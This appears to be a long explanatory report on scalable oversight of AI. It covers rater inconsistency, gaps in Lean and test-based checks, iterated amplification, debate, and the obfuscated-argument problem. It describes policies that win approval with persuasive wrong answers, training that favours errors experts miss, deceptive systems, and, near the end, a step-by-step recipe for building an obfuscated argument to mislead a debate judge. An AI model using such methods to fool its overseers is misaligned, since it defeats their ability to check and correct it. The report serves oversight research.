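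Such inconsistency does not always average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistency, because annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. A developer can detect the problem with little extra work by showing raters a few items twice or in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the annotators would produce a better reward model.

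More time helps raters avoid simple oversights, but a rater who spends thirty minutes on an item instead of three produces a tenth as many labels.

### Evidence and expertise

In the HealthBench dataset, physicians decide whether AI answers to health questions meet written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 of these decisions and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference.

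This and the repaired reading experiment both support giving raters more information. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. The developer also has to know which documents to provide, as with the copied novel.

Specialists are expensive even before they start work. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and still paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading first. They were doing research tasks rather than rating outputs, but a rater judging such work would need similar preparation.

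Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average. Some of this agreement is luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 59% agreement, then 84% gives a kappa of 0.61, which was the average in this study. Two physicians who checked answers against individual criteria for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, reached 0.51.

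Kappa can also be misleading because it can be low even when raters almost always agree. Three annotators in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) agreed 97% of the time on whether a legal analysis contained a required step, yet their kappa was only 0.14. Almost every analysis contained the step, so given how often they answered yes, they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

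Agreement between raters varies a good deal within a field. Physicians in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed on 92% of scores for one set of published case conferences but on only 67% for a set of landmark diagnostic cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored legal issues that a model had extracted from court judgments, and their scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale at least 89% of the time.

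Legal argument is harder to grade. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. The lowest and highest grades for an answer were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. Students wrote these answers, but the same kind of graders would mark a model's legal essay.

Programmers show a similar inconsistency. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed old changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They were working without their usual automated checks, which may explain some of the rejections.

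Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good or bad answers but disagree on borderline ones. As a model improves, more of the training comparisons will probably be between two good answers, so experts may become less consistent just as the developer comes to rely on them more.

### Bias, panels and unfamiliar concepts

Replacing unusually harsh or lenient raters may achieve little. In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

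Majority voting reduces mistakes that few raters make but amplifies mistakes that most of them make. Suppose three raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides. In the earlier example, a single rater had a 30% chance of approving a wrong answer from the honest policy and a 90% chance of approving one from the persuasive policy. For the panel, those chances would be 22% and 97%. The honest policy's score would fall from 0.54 to 0.52, and the persuasive policy's would rise from 0.90 to 0.97. The developer would pay three times as much for ratings that favour the wrong policy even more strongly.

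Discussion can do better than voting because one rater who notices an error can point it out to the others, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the error. Training raters helps against known biases, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement with the user. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers careful selection and training of judges, better review interfaces and structured deliberation, and concludes that they probably won't be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

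The clearest such limit would arise if an output depended on concepts no human has. The same paper suggests that a method for aligning a superintelligent system might rest on unfamiliar ideas, or on patterns learned from more data than any person could read. People can learn some new concepts, as they do in mathematics, and in those cases the difficulty is finding experts or taking the time to train raters. If nobody can learn the concept, spending more on raters will not help. The argument concerns future systems, and it is unclear how often it applies to present ones.

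### Where a machine can do the checking

A developer can check some outputs without a human rater, by running tests on a program or a proof checker on a proof written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The person who accepts the proof doesn't have to follow the argument. In 2026 OpenAI used Lean to check its system's proof that a smooth fluid, initially at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof resolved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

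Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If a translator forgets to require that the set contain at least one point, the formal statement is false. If the translator reverses "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement becomes "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as large", which is trivial because each point can be paired with itself. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement.

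Such mistakes are common even in careful work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, run by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended meaning. Reviewers need to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Automated provers help by attempting proofs and disproofs, because a suspiciously easy result often reveals a bad translation. In some cases the original English was at fault. One of Paul Erdős's problems needed several extra conditions to match what mathematicians had meant by it.

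The Navier–Stokes proof had an advantage because the collection already contained a formal statement of the problem. OpenAI's version changed only technical details such as notation, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof.

Even so, the Lean check does not cover everything in the ordinary mathematical paper that OpenAI also published. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest result in Lean needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The theorem is proved either way, and the written lemma may well be correct, but the Lean check provides no evidence that it is.

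Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of how this can hide an error. They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong: at x = 0 this gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have given the faulty proof full marks.

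*LeanSide* (2026) reports how often translation changes the meaning of a step in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the meaning had changed in 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), so the translation was least reliable for the steps that most needed checking. Often the system had repaired a student's version that would not compile.

Software tests leave more of the work unchecked than a proof checker does. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that verification engineers have long known a formal guarantee is only as good as its specification. A set of tests is a very incomplete specification. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their reviews. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke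 other code, and others were badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer agents may do better. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert on the LLVM compiler reviewed every AI-written fix that passed the tests. On bugs of medium difficulty, six of ten combinations of agent and model produced no valid fixes.

The tests also need checking. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details the instructions never mentioned. Others accept incomplete programs. Human engineers identified incomplete testing as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents. Five engineers reviewed each task that the initial screening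 had flagged.

Grading with a written checklist still requires judgement. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false claims into medical answers and had three language models grade the original and altered versions with the same criteria. On 8.8% of the pairs, one model scored the original higher, another scored the altered version higher, and the third scored them equally.

### Tasks that experts judge badly

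Many tasks have no clear criteria, but people still judge some of them well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reserves the term *hard-to-supervise task* for one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Most experts shared this mistake, so a panel of them would have confidently given the wrong answer.

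Research planning may be a task of this kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten experienced AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before these discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

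Discussion improved agreement only on preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterward, where it reached 68%. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49%, slightly lower than before discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

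The 77% figure is good for a benchmark but would be less useful for training. Much of the improvement came from discarding close calls, and a model that writes research proposals needs feedback on those too.

Nor is 77% a measure of accuracy. If two raters are each right with probability c and make their mistakes independently, they agree on a two-way choice with probability

$$c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. Shared mistakes would make the true accuracy lower. Nobody has carried out all these proposals to see which were best.

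Recordings of the discussions show which disagreements better working conditions might resolve. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and background reading should help with these. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More reading would not necessarily settle these, because the relevant facts may not exist yet and some of the differences are about priorities.

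A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion. This is fair, and longer reviews might raise agreement, but they would also take more expert time. Each group of five prompts already took four researchers two and a half hours, or two hours of expert time per prompt. At that rate, the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would have taken 66,000 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could pay for that many hours, but might not find enough experienced safety researchers to do the work.

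### Enough for now, or only a delay?

Expert raters and automatic checks arguably cover most of what developers now train models to do. Tests and proof checkers already provide much of the reward for coding and mathematics. For many medical and legal questions, specialists can recognise a bad answer when they have the documents and enough time. They only need to catch enough errors that honest work scores higher.

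Developers can also make easy improvements, such as showing raters what an output led to, or giving more weight to expert testers like those who had doubts about GPT-4o. When developers find a new weakness, they can correct the reward and train again.

The opposing argument is that each improvement in the raters happens once, while training continues. A specialist catches errors that a generalist would miss, but further training then favours the errors the specialist misses. Those errors may also be unfamiliar to reviewers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. AI agents can also produce far more work than specialists have time to read.

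This argument still partly applies to automatic checks, because humans must judge whether the specification is right. People increasingly use AI to write specifications too, including most of the recent contributions to *Formal Conjectures*. An error in a specification can affect every output that the check approves.

The two positions mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they appear to. Better raters and checks look adequate for programs with thorough tests, theorems with well-reviewed statements, and clinical questions with known answers. They already look inadequate for choosing between research proposals, where experienced people initially performed close to chance. They are also a poor basis for deciding whether the next model is safe to release. Physicists could abandon the aether after experiments contradicted it, but a developer who releases a dangerous system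 may not be able to correct the mistake.

Delay is also somewhat useful because it gives researchers time to develop other methods, but it becomes dangerous if a team does not notice when the delay has ended.

### Signs that raters no longer suffice

High approval and a stable reward-model accuracy are weak reassurance, as Wu's flipped labels show. A team would learn more from regular audits of outputs from the policy it is currently training. Several findings should worry it:

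- Specialists with several hours per item overturn a growing share of the approvals that ordinary raters gave in minutes.
- Raters find fewer of the errors that the team has deliberately planted. A steady detection rate is less informative, because the policy's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.
- Approval keeps rising, but later results do not improve. For example, users report as many bugs as before, or other researchers cannot reproduce the model's findings.
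- Raters agree with each other as much as ever, but are wrong more often on questions that time or experiment has since settled.
- Raters contradict themselves more often when the team repeats or rewords an item.
- More outputs pass the automatic checks, but experts reject a larger share of those that pass.
- Raters cannot confirm a known error even after someone has shown them where it is and given them as much time as they want. More time, documents or colleagues are then unlikely to help, and if no available specialist can confirm the error either, the team has run out of better raters to hire.

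## How recursive schemes are meant to keep the overseer informed

A developer who cannot hire better raters can give the existing ones model assistants. A person working with these assistants is an *amplified overseer*. In recursive schemes, the assistants improve along with the policy.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge alone. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person's first impression may be far from the best answer, and a developer who learned from results instead would wait ten years for each data point.

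In their method, a person H answers a question Q with the help of several copies of the current model X:

1. H thinks of a sub-question that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it.
2. H reads the answer and asks another sub-question, continuing for a fixed number of steps.
3. H combines what the copies said into an answer A.
4. The developer trains X to predict A from Q alone.
5. The improved X becomes the assistant for the next round.

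Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies working together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shortens this to Amp(M), where M is the model, and describes the basic scheme as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

At first X answers at random, so its help is useless and it can only learn from questions that H answers alone. Once X can handle these easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those too. H and X together stay modestly ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning from their joint answers. Because human time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines answers.

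### Checking a literature review

Suppose a model has written a long literature review, and the overseer has to decide whether it is original and accurate. A person working alone would need weeks to check it. Suppose also that every question splits into 20 smaller ones.

| Level | Questions | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | Is the review original and accurate? | The person, after reading 20 answers |
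| One | 20 | Do the claims in chapter 4 match the studies they cite? | A copy of the current model |
| Two | 400 | Does chapter 4 describe a particular trial fairly? | The same copy, as part of its answer about chapter 4 |
| Three | 8,000 | How many patients were in the trial's control group? | The same copy, again as part of that answer |

The overseer never reads more than 20 answers. After one round of training, a copy of the model is roughly as good as an unaided person, so the overseer gets 20 answers of that quality. After two rounds, each copy is roughly as good as a person who has had 20 such answers, and the overseer's 20 questions stand in for 400 smaller ones. After three rounds, they stand in for 8,000. The same work would take 8,421 people, including those who combine answers, or about 1,400 hours if each spent ten minutes.

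The person decides what to ask and what to conclude from the answers. They might ask whether the review leaves out important studies, whether it rewords existing text and whether its central argument is new. The assistants check the citations, compare passages and look for earlier versions of the argument. If they report that three of 180 citations are wrong and that the argument resembles one from an obscure thesis, the person decides whether the review still counts as original. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such value judgements from the way people combine answers, because no outside measure defines a good answer.

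Amplification could deal with the copied novel in this way. Three levels are enough to compare 400 passages with 20 possible sources each. Two more levels would bring the total to 3.2 million comparisons, enough to search a sizeable library, so the person wouldn't have to know in advance which book to check.

However, the trained model learns to give the answer directly instead of working through 8,000 questions. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own shortcuts, which may not resemble the way people divided up the question. These shortcuts make the method practical, but the model's answer may differ from the one that 8,000 careful checks would have produced.

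Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up questions, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, so they didn't test whether people can divide up a messy task like judging a literature review.

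### Recursive reward modeling and debate

Amplification can also supply a reward instead of an answer to imitate, which brings it closer to RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes a method of this kind, called *recursive reward modeling*. A developer first trains an agent A₁ on ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps a human rater evaluate the work of a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps the rater evaluate A₃, and so on.

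The assistant's task differs from that of the agent being evaluated. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the developer first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well. For the literature review, the assistants would check citations and search for similar texts.

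The scheme therefore depends on evaluation being easier than production. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* acknowledges exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where giving an answer is no harder than judging one, but argues that evaluation is easier again if the person also asks for an explanation. The smaller tasks also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the review omits inconvenient studies, training can push the omissions in any direction. One proposed safeguard is for one agent to suggest how to divide the evaluation and another to look for missed aspects.

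In *debate*, the helper is a second agent that argues against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two agents that each answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. (The judge can also be a weaker model, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).) Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration. In the literature review, a critic could lead the judge to chapter 4, then to one trial,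 then to one wrong number, so the judge would check only one of the 8,000 details. The method relies on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This hypothesis may fail if an argument is so long that nobody can find its flaw.

### The inductive argument

The argument that iterated amplification keeps the overseer ahead of the model has four premises:

1. The person knows everything relevant that the first model knows.
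2. The person and the current model together know everything relevant that the next model will know.
3. Training preserves what matters, so a model that learns from a trustworthy team is a trustworthy assistant.
4. The person can ask useful sub-questions and combine the answers.

Suppose the current model is a trustworthy assistant. The person combines its answers, and the two as a team then know what the next model knows about its own outputs, which meets jessicat's condition for informed oversight. Training the next model on the team's rewards produces another trustworthy assistant, and the same argument applies to the model after that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares this to a mathematical proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. The comparison holds only if small errors do not build up from one agent to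 the next, and the paper leaves open whether they do.

| Premise | With recursive oversight | With a fixed rater |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows what the first model knows | Needed | Needed, and plausible for a weak model |
| The overseer knows what each later model knows | Plausible if the assistants improve fast enough | Missing, because the rater gets no help |
| Training preserves what matters | Needed in every round, because each model helps to judge the next | Needed, but a flawed model does not become part of the next overseer |
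| The person can combine the answers | Needed | Not needed, because there are no sub-answers |

Recursion is a way to give the overseer enough knowledge to judge the model, but it makes the overseer depend on earlier models and on the person's ability to coordinate them.

Christiano and colleagues defend the claim about coordination by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting aims. Copies of a model that only try to answer the question in front of them should be easier to manage than people. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. Nor does the teamwork have to be efficient, since a single copy can still learn from a team of ten that does only 10% better than it does.

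That argument is about performance. A team can give better answers than the current model and still miss a fact that the next model uses. The claim that the team *knows* enough is therefore stronger and needs a definition.

### What it means to be better informed

Christiano tries to define universality formally in *Towards formalizing universality*. Suppose A is a question-answering system, such as a person with model assistants, and C is a computation A has to judge. Christiano wants A to be better informed than C about everything, including the conclusions C draws from data they both have.

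One can find out what A believes by asking it. This would not work for C, which may be unable to answer or may answer dishonestly. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and work out from its moves what it believes about the position. The method of ascription must not itself work out the answers that it credits to C. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question does not know any theorems, even though it answers "yes" when asked whether a true theorem is true.

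The obvious test would be whether A's beliefs are always more accurate than C's, but no system could pass it, because true information sometimes misleads. Someone who learns that a student studied all week will become more confident that the student passed, and will be further from the truth if the student failed. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A and 𝔼² those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ *epistemically dominates* 𝔼² if

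$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about what A and C believe, the observer's best estimate of X is what they expect A's estimate to be. Suppose the observer hears that A thinks there is a 70% chance that the review contains copied text, while C, which wrote it, puts the chance at 20%. If A dominates C, the observer settles on 70%.

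No fixed system can epistemically dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation it judges, and writes A[C] for the version that judges C. A system is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] would need only slightly more resources than C, perhaps some constant multiple. In a practical version, A[C] could also use C as a hint. For instance, debaters might share the internal activations of the model under discussion, which could save the overseer from searching a library for the source of a copied passage.

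### Why a universal overseer's rewards can be trusted

Let U(y) be the true value of an output y. The overseer, whose expectations are 𝔼¹, rewards each output with 𝔼¹[U(y)]. An agent with beliefs 𝔼² produces y instead of an alternative y′ because y earns the higher reward. Write X for the difference U(y) − U(y′). The agent's choice shows that 𝔼¹[X] is positive. Let Φ be this fact together with any simple fact about the agent's beliefs, such as that 𝔼²[X] is negative. Because the overseer dominates the agent,

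$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi\big] > 0$$

The inequality holds because the average of positive numbers is positive. So the overseer expects y to be better than y′, even after learning that the agent believes the opposite. If the agent had secretly known something that made y worse, the overseer would have taken it into account.

The earlier calculation for an informed overseer used the agent's point of view. This one uses the observer's, and requires the observer to trust the overseer's reasoning as well as its information. Both calculations assume that the agent actually chooses the output with the highest reward, and neither covers a model that behaves well in training but differently afterwards.

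### Doubts about the definition

The proof is reassuring only if the observer is right to trust the overseer. If they share a mistaken theory, the observer may trust the overseer on questions the overseer gets wrong, and the equation still holds. Christiano accepts that the condition is subjective and means that people do not *expect* the agent to trick the overseer. He considers this good enough because it removes their reason for worrying. But people who rely on a system may want more than having no visible reason to worry.

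The definition is also too strict because it requires the overseer to know every fact the observer knows. A commenter on the post pointed out that the equation fails if the observer has just thought of a random number. Christiano gives a similar example, in which a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from his point of view unless he believes she knows everything he knows. He regards this as a defect and hopes for a definition based on justified belief, but notes that philosophers have long worked on that problem without finding a solution he could use.

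*Nuances with ascription universality* questions what the overseer should examine, using the example of a system that deceives its developers. Suppose the system is replaced with an enormous table of everything it would have said. The table does no thinking, so it has no hidden beliefs for an overseer to miss, but its answers are just as deceptive. Something similar could happen when training compresses a powerful system into a simpler one. Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, and replied that the overseer should instead have to dominate the training process that produced it. So an overseer who can read all of a finished model's internals might still not know enough.

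The most serious doubt is whether a team that divides up its reasoning can capture intuition. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised form of amplification in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can in turn consult further copies. Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many in flashes of insight, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. The post accepts that people can verify such results through explicit, step-by-step reasoning, but doubts that such reasoning could reproduce the intuition behind them. One reply was that Ramanujan's thinking may have been less unusual than it seems, so a system that could imitate other outstanding mathematicians could probably imitate him.

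An overseer does not need to share an AI mathematician's intuitions if the AI provides proofs. Oversight becomes difficult when an intuition also supports conclusions that nobody can check. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance from a pattern in a scan, but a team of people who each examined a small patch could miss it.

Christiano answers that the overseer can learn to trust an intuition from its track record. A method that has made a thousand correct predictions deserves some confidence, even if nobody can explain it. But a method that is right only where people can check it could have the same record, just as the SmartVault's training data fitted both an honest reporter and one that simulated human judgement. The overseer would have to find the honest explanation more plausible before seeing the record.

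An overseer can also know that a method predicts well without knowing everything else it implies. Christiano describes a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. One entry is the forecast, and the others implicitly describe events in the world, but they have no labels showing which events. An overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good. To dominate the program, it must also work out what the other entries mean and whether to believe them. Christiano hopes that working this out is not much harder than finding the program was, but he calls the discussion speculative. He worries much more about opaque methods that simply work than about agents that design other agents, because an overseer who understands the designer's reasons can use them to understand the new design.

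Even if people can decode such methods, doing so could take too many resources for the scheme to work. A commenter on the Ramanujan post argued that understanding an algorithm might take far more than a constant multiple of the effort of running it. If an overseer always needs three times the model's resources, a model 100 times larger needs an overseer 100 times larger, but if the overseer's needs grow with the square of the model's size, it must be 10,000 times larger.

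## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

To refute a lie in a debate, a debater has to show the judge where it is. A debater with limited resources may be sure that the opponent's conclusion is false but unable to find the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). They had encountered it in experiments where people stood in for AI systems and debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics.

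### Physics debates before lay judges

*Writeup* describes the early experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. Two people who understood a problem well played the debaters. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, which requires careful thought but little mathematics. One example is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

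Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims, and each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" meant the ice alone in one claim and the ice plus the air inside it in another. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Nobody can copy a person, so in human debates a teammate who has seen only the earlier part answers instead.

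Another problem remained after these changes. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, ignoring friction, the distances must be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say which step failed.

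By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. In their examples, there seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without checking every claim. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake.

This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written several of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

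### What the judge sees

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three further conditions hold:

- A small number of wrong steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that a simple search will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

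A long argument for a true conclusion can look almost the same as one with a hidden flaw. Both may depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that the argument for the true conclusion contains a mistake without saying where.

| | Long honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| The debater who made it | "A mistake is unlikely enough to trust this" | "A mistake is unlikely enough to trust this" |
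| The opponent | "There is a mistake, but I can't find it" | "There is a mistake, but I can't find it" |
| What the judge finds by checking one step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

The honest debater could solve this problem by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake in the honest argument if there were one. But that may not be true, or the debater may not know whether it is. Even if the debater does know, their knowledge may rest only on an intuition built from many examples, which the judge has no reason to share.

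Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the error 1% of the time. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, finding ten correct steps would lower the probability that it is obfuscated only from 50% to 49.7%. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the error. A debater who knew where the error was could lead the judge to it in ten rounds by naming the faulty half of the remaining steps each time, but one who had to guess would choose correctly all ten times only about once in 1,000 attempts.

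The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. But if each of 30 necessary claims independently has a 96% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being sound. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

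The judge also needs a policy for debaters who say an argument contains a mistake they cannot find. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge ignores such claims, but long honest arguments lose if the judge believes them. Irving and colleagues noticed a related difficulty in 2018. They wanted judges to reward debaters who admitted ignorance and showed that it was justified, but saw that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

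Random checks work much better on arguments that can survive some errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Suppose the claim is false, but a debater says that 66 papers support it. At least 17 of those 66 do not, and ten random checks would find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could make it false, and ten checks would find that paper only 20% of the time.

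Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for errors, or if it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. Numbers like it help protect websites and banking because there is no known practical way to recover the primes with a conventional computer. There have been recent rumours of an AI breakthrough, but no laboratory has publicly demonstrated one, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

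Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debater then proves that the test is reliable, first by proving a lemma and then by showing that the lemma implies the test is right. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

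1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to keep identifying the false one as the debate narrows the range. The first choice can be easy, because the smaller of two prime factors is never above the number's square root, but the task becomes hard when the dishonest debater splits the remaining range again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with many intervals, where the dishonest debater claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and be confident that a factor exists, but neither can find it efficiently.

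The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's objection by claiming that a step in the proof of the primality test is wrong, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look too different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If the opponent can't find a mistake in the short proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means very little. A judge could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a famously hard search. The physics arguments worry them more because those arguments contain no such obvious hard search. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

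### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works without knowing whether the answer is true:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would help your case even if it were false, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
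4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same again for the claims you now have to defend.

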